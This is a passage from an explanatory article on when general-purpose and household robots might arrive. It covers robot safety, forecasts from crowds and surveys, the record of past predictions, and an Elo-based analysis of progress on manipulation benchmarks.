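The newsletter Understanding AI argues that the problem is economic. Robot companies can teach a robot almost any single task with enough effort, but businesses have usually already automated the tasks worth that much effort with conventional machines. The remaining work is varied, so a robot must cope with new objects cheaply. One robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and its maker, Galbot, had to train it on every new product. Galbot says that newer robots are twice as fast and that each product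 takes only five minutes of training. Pete Florence, who runs the robot company Generalist, described a harder case to the newsletter, in which a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given a backpack with buckles.

Generalist and another company, Skild AI, announced in August 2026 that their latest models could learn a new task from a single demonstration. If that works reliably, it removes most of the economic objection, since one demonstration takes very little work compared with eight hours of guided sock-turning. Learning from one demonstration would not by itself produce a robot that can work all afternoon. People spend several hours rebuilding an engine or assembling kitchen cabinets, while neither of the tasks Holson labelled "long horizon" takes more than five minutes. The newsletter's forecast is that the remaining problems will take "many years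 — maybe even decades".

### Full-size robots that fall over

Brooks also argues that humanoids' legs make their falls dangerous. People walk with springy muscles and tendons, which store energy at each step and return it at the next. Today's humanoids are stiff, and their motors keep them upright by pumping in energy whenever they start to topple. If the robot recovers, its legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground, but if it falls, they can swing fast and hit whatever is in the way.

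Small humanoids seem fairly safe, but size makes a large difference. If every length in a robot grows by a factor $s$, its volume, and so its mass $m$, grows by $s^3$. At the same speed $v$, its energy of motion grows equally:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \propto s^3.$$

A robot that is 50% taller carries $1.5^3 = 3.375$ times the energy, and one that is twice as tall carries $2^3 = 8$ times. The true figure may be higher, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only as $s^2$. A robot twice as tall would have eight times the mass on legs four times as strong, so its makers would have to thicken the legs, adding more mass. Brooks's calculation also leaves out the height of the fall. The energy that gravity adds is proportional to mass times height, or $s^4$, so a robot twice as tall would gain 16 times as much.

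Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. In the same forecast for the decade to 2036, he predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people without new kinds of mechanical systems.

The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power, but a robot that balances with its motors falls over when they stop. Motors also sometimes stop when nobody wants them to. Operators of the G1, a popular humanoid from Unitree, get five to 15 minutes of work from it before it has to cool for ten minutes. Some of Agility's robots collapsed when they crouched because a circuit board that flexed over thousands of steps had started to disconnect a cable.

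Engineers can reduce these dangers. The scaling argument assumes that a big robot is an enlarged copy of a small one, but 1X has made its household humanoid light and compliant so that it does less harm if it falls. Even so, the company has excluded families with young children from its home tests. A commenter on Brooks's essay, writing for Agility, called 24 months, or late 2027, a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial workplace. Brooks replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." In August 2026 Agility still kept its working robots fenced off from people, though it planned to have them work outside the fences soon and slow down or stop whenever someone came close.

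Builders can also use wheels to avoid the problem, since a wheeled robot stays upright when it loses power. But it can't climb stairs, which rules out many homes. The safety argument is therefore strongest for care work, where the robot has to touch and support a frail person. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids in the care homes of 2036 and warn that this "will remain a fiction without robotics safety". Brooks says nobody has shown a robot that can repeatedly do even one care job, such as helping someone out of bed.

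### How long a demonstration takes to become a product

The date of 2036 comes partly from a rule of thumb. Brooks has rarely seen a new technology get into working robots less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. In September 2025 he had not yet seen a laboratory demonstration of real dexterity, so he concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he blames forecasts of earlier dates on people expecting exponential progress to continue and misjudging how long deployment takes.

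Self-driving cars fit the rule. In 2015 the head of Google's project, Chris Urmson, hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. More than a decade later, Understanding AI counts 11 cities where Waymo's cars carry passengers.

Neural networks for speech recognition spread much faster, because people already owned the phones and companies only had to replace the software. LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers, basically every mobile speech recognizer used one. Robot makers could deploy better policies the same way, as long as the arms and grippers already in use are good enough to run them. If Brooks is right that robots also need hands that can feel, somebody has to invent those hands, make them durable and put them on new machines, and ten years is a reasonable guess for how long that would take.

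## What surveys and forecasting crowds expect, and how past forecasts fared

Levine and Brooks each have a company that gains if investors share their view of robots. Forecasting sites and surveys collect predictions from larger groups, most of whose members don't sell robots. Many of the dates these groups give fall between Levine's and Brooks's.

### What the forecasting crowds expect

Participants on Metaculus spread probability over possible dates. The median is the date by which the crowd thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. The site also gives a range that covers the middle half of the probability.

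In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for "a reliable and general household robot" was April 2032. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance to a date before March 2029, which is earlier than Levine's 2030, and the same chance to a date after December 2037. The median had been August 2032 a month earlier, so differences of a few months mean little.

The crowd expects a much longer wait for a robot that can change a baby's nappy. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) concerns a robot that the public can buy and that does this "reliably and safely" without help. The median forecast was July 2041. About a year earlier, in October 2024, it had been June 2040, so the expected wait had not become shorter. This target is harder than the household one because a baby wriggles and is easy to hurt, and because the robot has to be on sale, whereas the household question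 only requires somebody to develop one.

Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* lists some newer questions from the Epoch AI Robotics Series. In December 2026, a small group expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. That is hard to reconcile with the household date, since building a house seems harder than cleaning one. The crowd may have become more optimistic since late 2025, or a dozen or so people may be too few for the dates to be consistent. The same page shows an 80% chance that some organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project would build many more robots, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more capable.

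The probability on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. The question is whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000. The reasons listed include progress in learning from video, Chinese government support, and the many robots that already cost less than $20,000. The target is fairly easy, since a robot could learn tasks from video and still fail at half of them. Even so, the rise suggests that forecasters might now give an earlier date for the household robot too.

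Assembling a personal computer has the earliest forecast date of the skills in the table. The date comes from the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. Standardized parts make the task easier, but it still requires millimetre precision.

| Target | Crowd's median, with the middle half where available | Forecasters | Date of the figure |
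|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's humanoid available to US consumers | May 2029 (July 2027 – June 2033) | 161 | October 2025 |
| Robots on the market can build a personal computer unaided | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| Reliable and general household robot | April 2032 (March 2029 – December 2037) | 53 | November 2025 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house unaided | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
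| Robot on sale that can change a nappy | July 2041 (November 2033 – September 2061) | 18 | November 2025 |

People may buy household robots well before the robots are reliable. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that companies will have sold 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031, more than a year before the median date for a reliable household robot. Both estimates can be right if customers will pay for a robot that does a few chores and sometimes needs a person's help. A headline in Fortune's *Home robots* describes a $20,000 humanoid that unloads the dishwasher and waters plants, "but it still needs help".

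### A bet on 2030

On Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, users can bet on whether a reliable and general household robot will be developed before January 1, 2030. The criteria come unusually close to requiring human-level physical interaction, at least for housework. The robot must find its way around a variety of homes, including multi-story ones, handle fragile things safely, and do at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care. Laundry includes everything from sorting to ironing and putting clothes away.

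The robot must do chores at least as well as most people, but it can take up to five times as long. It can fail on at most 5% of chores, and any error that a person has to fix counts as a failure. At that rate, a robot that did ten chores a day would need help about every other day. Independent reviewers or users must document its work in real homes, but it doesn't have to be for sale.

Levine's robot housekeeper would have to work for months on one set of instructions, which is more than the market requires. No robot has come close to meeting either standard. Figure's humanoids finished 56% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, and those trials covered three chores. Many robots would also be too slow to meet the market's speed requirement.

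A trader's comment suggests that the market price was near 40% in August 2024. It was 67% in January 2025, 52% in July, 53% in November and about 49% at the end of the year. Robots improved during 2025, but the market's deadline also came a year closer, so a flat or falling price doesn't mean traders thought progress had stopped. When one trader asked why the price hadn't risen, another answered that people had become less optimistic about AI timelines in general.

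Traders also disagreed about how to interpret company videos. After Figure released a new humanoid, one argued that the robot could now do every part of the laundry except ironing, at least imperfectly. Another replied that an edited promotional video didn't show that the robot was close to doing any of those steps reliably.

The Manifold price was higher than the Metaculus forecast implied. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by March 2029 and 50% by April 2032. If the probability grows steadily between those dates, it reaches about 32% at the start of 2030:

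$$25\% + 25\% \times \frac{10\ \text{months}}{37\ \text{months}} \approx 32\%.$$

In the same month, Manifold traders put the probability at 53%. The two questions have almost the same name, but small differences in their criteria might explain part of the gap. The betting may also explain some of it, because a trader who thinks the price is wrong has to tie up play money for years to profit, and several ran short. One said he would buy up to 70% if he had unlimited funds, while another was confident in his position but had little left to bet. The Metaculus figure is probably the better guide because it doesn't depend on who has play money to spare.

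### What researchers said in surveys

The big surveys of AI researchers included physical tasks in a long list of questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, and each milestone went to a random group of at least 24 people. In the published timelines, reaching a milestone meant matching or beating an expert or professional. The respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years, or by 2026.

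They also gave dates for whole jobs, expecting machines to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and performing surgery by 2053. Researchers who had studied in Asia thought machines could replace retail salespeople in about ten years, while those who had studied in North America thought it would take about 20.

The wording of the question mattered even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A different group, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, gave an average answer of 122 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Different phrasing could easily have shifted any single date from these surveys by decades.

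Roboticists gave only slightly later dates for human-level machine intelligence than other AI researchers did. Grace and colleagues compared their result, a median of 2057 among machine learning researchers, with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which the median was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for other AI experts. The question covered intelligence in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what the groups thought of robot hands.

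In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 16 researchers estimated the chance that AI would be able to fold laundry within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median estimates were 55%, 92% and 99%. The ten-year estimates varied widely, from 10% to 100%, and a quarter of the researchers gave 27% or less.

The ten-year deadline is 2029. Robots already fold clothes they haven't seen before, but they are slow and often fail on harder garments. If a robot has to match a professional, as in the 2016 survey, it still has to improve a good deal in three years to meet the deadline.

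Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers, in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Google had announced RT-2 only three months earlier, so the respondents had seen very little of the approach behind most of today's leading robot policies.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when they expect AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The definition leaves out physical jobs such as cleaning, cooking, caring and building, so these answers aren't forecasts for robots.

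The panel's first round included robots as one detail in a broad scenario, in which household robots could make a cup of coffee and AI could also write respectable short stories and plan family holidays. A panellist could easily expect AI to write such stories without expecting robots to make coffee. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected its account of the results because it had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, when the question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements.

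### A roboticist who changed his mind

Holson, who devised the household challenges that Physical Intelligence took on, used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. In the July 2026 issue of Scientific American, he says they are at least six years away, arriving in 2032 at the earliest.

Holson had tried to choose tasks of graded difficulty. He expected robots to do some of the easiest in a month or two, many of the others within the next six months, and the hardest after a year to 18 months. Physical Intelligence did 11 of the 15 in about three months by the magazine's count, or ten by Understanding AI's. Holson had assumed that using a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the robots managed with cameras and more demonstrations.

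Holson still thinks a successful video is a long way from a product. In his experience, changing the table, the lighting or the sock can make such a robot fail, and each step towards handling more situations takes about ten times as much data. At that rate, if one setting takes three days of recording, two further steps would take 300 days, unless the company hires more operators. Like Brooks, he also cites how long self-driving cars took.

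Wang, Unitree's founder, gives a similar timeline of two to ten years, but only for the industry's breakthrough. Fortune reported in August 2026 that he still thought the breakthrough was years away, even after Unitree's shares had risen 460%. If a dependable household product takes several years more, his optimistic case is consistent with the crowd's forecast of 2032, and his pessimistic case extends to about 2040.

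### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts are now old enough to check. *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, which Stone, Brooks and colleagues wrote for a Stanford panel in 2016, predicted that cheap, safe robot arms in research laboratories would lead to manipulation skills that could be used in homes "perhaps around 2025". That was a good forecast if it meant that experimental robots would do a few chores in real homes, but too early if it meant that people would have robots with useful arms at home. Rodney Brooks, who was on the panel, would now reject such an optimistic forecast.

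*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) sets more detailed targets for what robots should learn within five, ten and 20 years. The targets depended on large and sustained public funding, so a missed target isn't quite a failed forecast. They still show what a large group of researchers considered feasible.

The five-year goals, due in 2024, were for robots to combine data from several kinds of sensor well enough to work robustly in cluttered scenes, and to learn from instructions and demonstrations by ordinary people in everyday settings. Researchers have built systems that learn in roughly this way. But robots still weren't robust by early 2026, when Epoch AI found that they became less reliable as tasks got longer and surroundings more varied. The people who train them are also mostly company staff or paid operators.

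By 2029, robots are supposed to handle unfamiliar objects, including soft ones and liquids, across a broad set of tasks, and work safely around people in homes and care settings. Progress on handling objects looks good, since robots have already folded unfamiliar clothes and made coffee. Safety looks further behind, since Agility still fences off its working robots.

The roadmap put dexterous handling of any object and safe physical help for people in its last stage, around 2040. Metaculus forecasters expect a robot that can change nappies at about the same time.

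In 2018, Brooks predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would arrive no earlier than 2028. He gave the same date for deployed robots that carry a parcel from a vehicle into a house and leave it inside the front door. In mid-2026, he marked both predictions correct 18 months early because he saw no realistic chance that either kind of robot would arrive before 2028.

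He recalls a 2019 film in which a humanoid gets out of a van and takes a package to a doorstep. The route had three steps and one electric scooter in the way. In 2026 he thought robots were not much closer to doing even that, let alone coping with a messy street. He argues that today's food delivery robots also fall far short, because every delivery needs three people: one to load the robot, the customer to unload it, and a remote operator ready to take over.

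### Why "no earlier than" is hard to get wrong

Brooks was right about both dates, but a late arrival can't prove this type of forecast wrong. His prediction would still be correct if a care robot arrived in 2090, though that would count heavily against a forecaster whose median was 2028.

Brooks now puts the care robot "much, much further away" than 2028. He also writes that he was "overly optimistic" about when cities would begin to ban human drivers from large areas, so his prediction that this would happen no earlier than 2027 "is safe".

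Brooks's predictions were still worth making, because other people expected these things sooner. He deserves credit for doubting them, but his "by" dates test his timing better. He predicted that a city would introduce such a ban by 2031, and now thinks that date is in "grave danger". So even Brooks, a well-known sceptic, seems to have expected some changes too early.

Holson's "at least six years" is the same kind of forecast, but it is more revealing that he cut his minimum by nine years after seeing what robots could do.

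Vague forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes Jensen Huang telling journalists in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away", which nobody can yet show to be false. His later claim that robots would reach human level in 2026 was specific enough to be proved wrong.

Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, also made a prediction that was too early. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he recalls visiting a university where Starship's wheeled robots delivered lunch along the pavements. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later Starship had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he doubts that they needed a technological breakthrough. He suspects they were held back by the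 costs of making them more reliable, repairing them and paying people to look after them.

### Whether people underestimate robots too

By contrast, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in other kinds of AI. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

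Past forecasts have underestimated AI progress in some cases but not all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts expected AI to reach a certain coding score by the end of 2030, but a model reached it soon after the survey closed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

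The record doesn't justify moving every robot forecast earlier to correct for this. Holson's tasks do fit Todd's pattern, since a roboticist chose specific tasks and guessed when a robot would first do them, and robots did most of them sooner. But that is only one set of fifteen tasks, and the robots still failed about half the time.

Predictions that robots would be in wide use were more often too optimistic. Lee's delivery robots spread more slowly than he expected. Musk's humanoids missed their dates, as did the universal robots that Moravec expected by 2010. These are only a few examples, and company leaders have reasons to promise early dates. Still, the difference makes sense, because companies can release software much faster than they can build, deliver and repair machines.

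The household question on Metaculus is about when a robot will be *developed*, a milestone somewhere between a laboratory result and a product. If forecasters are underestimating robots' abilities as Holson did, their forecast of April 2032 could be too late. There is much less reason to expect the nappy robot earlier than forecast, because it has to be safe enough to sell to parents.

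## What the trend in manipulation benchmarks shows

Holson's fifteen tasks are a small sample for judging how fast robots are improving, and benchmarks provide a much larger one. A manipulation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually in simulation, with rules about starting positions, time limits and scoring, so that laboratories can compare policies under the same conditions. Once the best policies complete nearly all the tasks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated.

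*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combines results from four benchmarks to measure how fast the whole field is improving. It finds that the best policy has improved about ten times as fast since June 2026 as it did before, and forecasts that the hardest benchmark will saturate around September 2027. Saturating that benchmark would not mean that robots had reached human-level manipulation, so the result doesn't make Levine's forecast of 2030 look cautious. Parts of the benchmark forecast are still more impressive than they first appear.

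### The four benchmarks

The oldest of these benchmarks is LIBERO, from June 2023, in which one simulated arm works at a table. Its 40 tasks include putting a bowl in a top drawer. Policies train on demonstrations of the same tasks before the test.

SimplerEnv, from May 2024, recreates two real laboratory set-ups in simulation. One of its tasks is to put an apple in a drawer. Policies for one of the set-ups are usually trained on recordings of a real robot, so they also have to cope with the change from real images to simulated ones.

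Many everyday jobs need two hands. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes 50 simulated tasks for a pair of arms, such as handing a block from one arm to the other or placing a can of sauce to the left of a pot. Each task has a clean version and a randomized one, in which the software scatters other objects on the table and changes the background, lighting and table height. When the benchmark came out, the policy π0, trained on 50 clean demonstrations of each task, succeeded in 46% of attempts on the clean versions and 16% on the randomized ones.

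*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is much harder. Its 42 simulated tasks fall into five kinds. Generalization tasks put up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. Precision tasks include inserting tubes into narrow holes. Long-horizon tasks, such as sorting a set of objects into the right places, have many steps. In one Memory task, an object moves out of sight on a conveyor belt, and the robot must later pick out another of the same type. Open tasks require skills that appear in the training data, but for goals that don't.

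The RoboDojo team trained and tested 30 policies. The best of them succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

### Putting policies and tasks on one scale

A policy tested only on LIBERO is hard to compare with one tested only on RoboDojo. Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and they solve it by using the results of pupils who sat both. Yang and colleagues applied this method to 395,092 trials by 44 policies, released between December 2022 and October 2026, on 212 test cases. A test case is a task under particular conditions, so the clean and randomized versions of a RoboTwin task count separately. About three quarters of the trials came from public leaderboards, and the team ran most of the others. Twenty-five of the policies were tested on at least two of the four benchmarks, and their results link the benchmarks together.

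The scale is the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. Each test case $t$ has a difficulty $\beta_t$, and each policy $m$ has a level $L_{ms}$ on each benchmark setting $s$. The policy's expected score is

$$P_{mt} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\beta_t - L_{ms})/400}}, \qquad L_{ms} = \mu_m + \gamma_{ms}.$$

A policy has an expected score of 50% on a task whose difficulty equals the policy's level, and 91% on a task 400 points below its level. The level combines a general capability $\mu_m$, which is the same across all settings, with an offset $\gamma_{ms}$ for being unusually good or bad on one setting. Scores include partial credit for unfinished attempts, except on RoboTwin 2.0, which records only success or failure.

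Take WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, a vision-language-action model from the company X Square Robot, which tops the ranking. Its general capability is 2078 and its offset on RoboDojo is 117, so its level there is 2195. RoboDojo's median task has a difficulty of 2250. The expected score is therefore

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2250-2195)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{0.1375}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 1.37} \approx 42\%.$$

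With no offset, it would be 27%.

Yang and colleagues describe this policy as about 18 times as capable as RT-1, the best policy of 2022, meaning that its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 18 times as high. RT-1 has roughly even odds of putting SimplerEnv's apple in the drawer, so multiplying them by 18 gives a success rate of about 95%. The same multiplication barely changes the success rate on a task that RT-1 could already do reliably.

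To check the scale, the team hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark, refitted the model, and predicted the hidden results from the policy's other benchmarks. In 61 such tests, the predicted mean score was off by 6.8 percentage points on average. Guessing that a policy would do as well as the other policies on the same tasks gave an error of 11.9 points. So a policy's performance on some benchmarks helps predict its performance on others to some extent.

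It carries over less well between one-armed and two-armed robots. Predictions of RoboTwin scores from LIBERO results alone were off by 12.9 points, worse than the simple guess. The largest error was for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy whose developers had tuned a version for LIBERO. The model predicted a score of 58% on LIBERO, but the policy scored 97%, though it almost never succeeds on RoboDojo.

The comparison between benchmarks also rests on an assumption that no data can confirm. Adding 100 points to both the difficulty of every RoboDojo task and every policy's offset on RoboDojo would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the team had to choose where to place RoboDojo relative to the other benchmarks. They assumed that a panel of well-known policies is, on average, neither unusually good nor unusually bad on any benchmark. If those policies are in fact unusually bad on RoboDojo, the scale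 overstates the difficulty of its tasks.

### How fast policies have improved

Across all 44 policies, general capability rose by about 171 points a year (95% interval 116–238). At that pace, if the typical policy scores 50% on a task one year, the typical policy a year later would score about 73%.

The trend was different for the best policies. The record rose by about 70 points a year from RT-1 in December 2022 to G0.5, a policy from the company Galaxea, in June 2026. It then rose by 257 points in the four months to late October, a rate of about 730 points a year. That gain was slightly larger than the gain over the previous three and a half years.

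Progress among the top models seems to have been slow until the middle of 2026, even if we set aside RT-1, whose rating may mislead because it rests on SimplerEnv alone. π0.5 and G0.5 were tested on the same three benchmarks, and G0.5, released 14 months later, rated only 59 points higher, or about 50 points a year.

The recent speed-up is also visible without the Elo scale. On RoboTwin's randomized tasks, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. On RoboDojo, the best average score rose from 21% to 42% within four months of the benchmark's release. Some of the RoboDojo gain may just reflect teams learning how to train for a new benchmark, but that can't easily explain the jump on RoboTwin, which had been out for over a year.

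World-action models may be part of the explanation. Six of the eight highest-rated policies are of this type, and all six came out in September or October. This fits LeCun's view that robots should predict the results of their actions, but it doesn't settle his argument with the makers of vision-language-action models, because one of their models is still in first place.

The exact figure of 730 is doubtful because it comes from eight record-setting policies in about four months, and five of the eight had run only one benchmark. For those five, the data can't separate general capability from skill at that particular benchmark. The model treats 82% of such a policy's distance from the average as general capability, whatever the true share is. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite has run only RoboDojo, in a version named "WALL-OSS 1.0 Lite RoboDojo", so its general capability may well be lower than its rating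 of 2078. But a version of PrismWAM, a world-action model, rates just 22 points lower and has run both RoboTwin and RoboDojo, so the speed-up still looks real.

### When RoboDojo will saturate

Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of its tasks. By this definition, every benchmark but RoboDojo is already saturated.

| Benchmark | Difficulty of median task | Months from release to saturation | Tasks on which the best policy expects at least 50% |
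|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1024 | At most 12 | 100% |
| SimplerEnv | 1471 | 7 and 21 (two set-ups) | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | 1524 | 0 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized | 1932 | 16 | 96% |
| RoboDojo | 2250 | Not yet saturated | 44% |

A policy needs a level of 2758 points to saturate RoboDojo. The best general capability is 2078 points, which leaves a gap of 680. The predicted date of saturation depends almost entirely on how fast one expects policies to close that gap.

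| Assumed pace | Basis | Time to gain 680 points | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 points a year | Best policy since June 2026 | 0.9 years | September 2027 |
| 171 points a year | All policies since December 2022 | 4 years | Late 2030 |
| 70 points a year | Best policy before June 2026 | Nearly 10 years | Mid-2036 |

The published forecast is September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028. The dates in 2030 and 2036 come from dividing the gap by the slower paces and are not in the paper. The published interval accounts for uncertainty about which tasks and policies happen to be in the data, but it is much too narrow because it is calculated as if the pace since June were certain to continue.

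The paper also includes forecasts based on other assumptions. RoboDojo would saturate in February 2028 at the average pace of the last six months, and in January 2029 at the average pace of the last twelve. A forecast from levels on RoboDojo itself gives June 2027. This has the advantage of not depending on where RoboDojo was placed relative to the other benchmarks, but progress on a benchmark can slow down after the first few months. If levels on RoboDojo rose only as fast as levels on RoboTwin's randomized tasks did in the 16 months after release, about 200 points a year, saturation would come in 2029.

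A date between mid-2027 and 2029 seems most likely. A date of 2036 would require progress to slow immediately to its pace before June, and nothing in the autumn's results suggests that it has. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, an LLM agent (a general-purpose language model that controls the robot through software tools), scored 65% on RoboDojo. It is excluded from the fit because its results for individual tasks aren't public, but with an average that high, it has probably passed the difficulty of the median task. In the main forecast, a policy doesn't reach that level until January 2027.

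New manipulation benchmarks have become harder by about 370 points a year. If that trend continues, the next one would arrive around July 2027, with tasks ranging from about 2240 to 3070 points. If the best robot policies keep improving at their recent pace, they would saturate it within about eight months of its release.

### How saturation compares with human performance

An expected score of 50% is a low standard for household work. The bet on Manifold, for example, requires a robot to complete at least 95% of chores. To score 95% on a task, a policy needs a level about 512 points above the task's difficulty, since $400 \log_{10}(0.95/0.05) \approx 512$. A policy would need a level of about 3270 to score at least 95% on nine tenths of RoboDojo's tasks. Policies would reach that level eight months after saturation at 730 points a year, or three years after it at 171 points a year. These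 figures assume that the last few failures are no harder to remove than the formula implies. LIBERO is the only benchmark on which any policy has reached 90% on nine tenths of the tasks, and that took 21 months, compared with at most 12 for the 50% standard.

Yang and colleagues don't place people on their scale, but the RoboDojo team did test people. Three experts controlled the simulated arms in virtual reality, with the same time limits and success criteria as the policies. Each had more than 1,000 hours of practice, and all three had helped to record the training data. They succeeded in 76% of attempts and averaged a score of 80% with partial credit.

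This makes saturation look more impressive. The published spread of task difficulties allows a rough estimate of the average score for a policy at any level. The estimate is about 85% for a policy at 2758. The same method gives 41% for today's leader, whose actual score is 42%. So if the forecast is right, a policy could do about as well as expert human operators on RoboDojo's simulated tasks before the end of 2027.

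But the success rate of experts steering simulated arms is a poor estimate of how well an ordinary adult would do by hand. The experts did worst on precision tasks, succeeding 64% of the time, compared with 88% on generalization tasks. People controlling real arms did all 18 of RoboDojo's real-world tasks without failing, while the best policy managed 12.8%. The real tasks differ from the simulated ones, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the simulation or its controls made the experts fail more often. An adult doing the simulated tasks by hand would probably succeed far more than 80% of the time.

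The policies also had more preparation than a person would need. RoboDojo supplies 100 demonstrations for each of 34 simulated tasks. A guest can put the cups away after being told once where they go.

Human-level physical interaction involves far more than any of these benchmarks tests. All four data sets come from simulation. RoboDojo's two arms stand 0.6 metres apart at a table, so a robot could get full marks without being able to carry an object to another room. Chen and colleagues plan to add more features, including hands with fingers, touch, whole-body movement and moving around a room.

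Four benchmarks are also a small sample. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and related systems, 37 of which test policies on tasks such as manipulation. Some of the others test skills that the four mostly leave out. *KinDER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 25 simulated environments where a robot has to reason about physical limits, for example by sweeping many small objects into a drawer, using a box to carry several things at once, or fitting objects into a tight space. Huang, Li and colleagues tried 13 methods, from classical planning to large pretrained models, and found that existing methods struggled with many of the environments. Nobody has put these environments on the same Elo scale, so it is unclear whether the recent burst of progress extends to them.

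### High scores from fragile policies

In 2025, policies that did well on a saturated benchmark often couldn't do similar tasks elsewhere, which makes such benchmarks weaker evidence of what robots can do. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one feature of the LIBERO tests at a time, such as the position of the camera, the starting pose of the arm, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. One of them, π0, succeeded in 94% of attempts with the original set-up, but in 16% when the camera was moved and 7% when the arm started in a different pose, although a person would hardly notice either change.

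Rewording the instructions did less harm, but worryingly, that seems to be because the model relied on them so little. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. It had apparently learned to recognize the scene and carry out the movement that went with it.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, showed how little a policy needs to do well on LIBERO. They trained a model with only 90 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and no previous training on robot data. The model couldn't read instructions, so they gave it a code for each task. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four groups of tasks, and scored 92% on the fourth, which has the longest tasks. The leading policies may be less limited than this model, but a score in the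 high nineties on LIBERO can't distinguish them from a policy that is equally limited.

SimplerEnv has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't restrict where the training data comes from. X-VLA, a policy trained broadly on real and simulated robots, scored 95.8% on the tasks for one of the two set-ups. Jiang and colleagues reached 94.8% on the same tasks by training a very small policy for each task on 120 demonstrations, recorded in conditions very similar to the test's. A high score may therefore come from broad skill or from training data that closely resembles the test.

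Researchers also put a lot of weight on small differences in scores. Only about a fifth of the claims to have beaten the LIBERO record can be shown to be statistically significant from the published averages. The simulator version can also affect scores. In one LIBERO task whose starting scene changed with an update, Yang and colleagues saw π0's successes rise from 11 to 37 out of 50.

Policies have become less fragile over the past year. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a world-action model that scored 98.2% on the original LIBERO tests and 87.8% on the altered ones. It succeeded 96% of the time when the arm started in a different pose, compared with 7% for π0 a year earlier. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the objects remained difficult. Another model, tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) with no extra training for the altered scenes, fell from 96.8% to 80%. A policy that loses 10 to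 17 points when the scene changes isn't yet dependable, but it has clearly learned more than a fixed sequence of movements.

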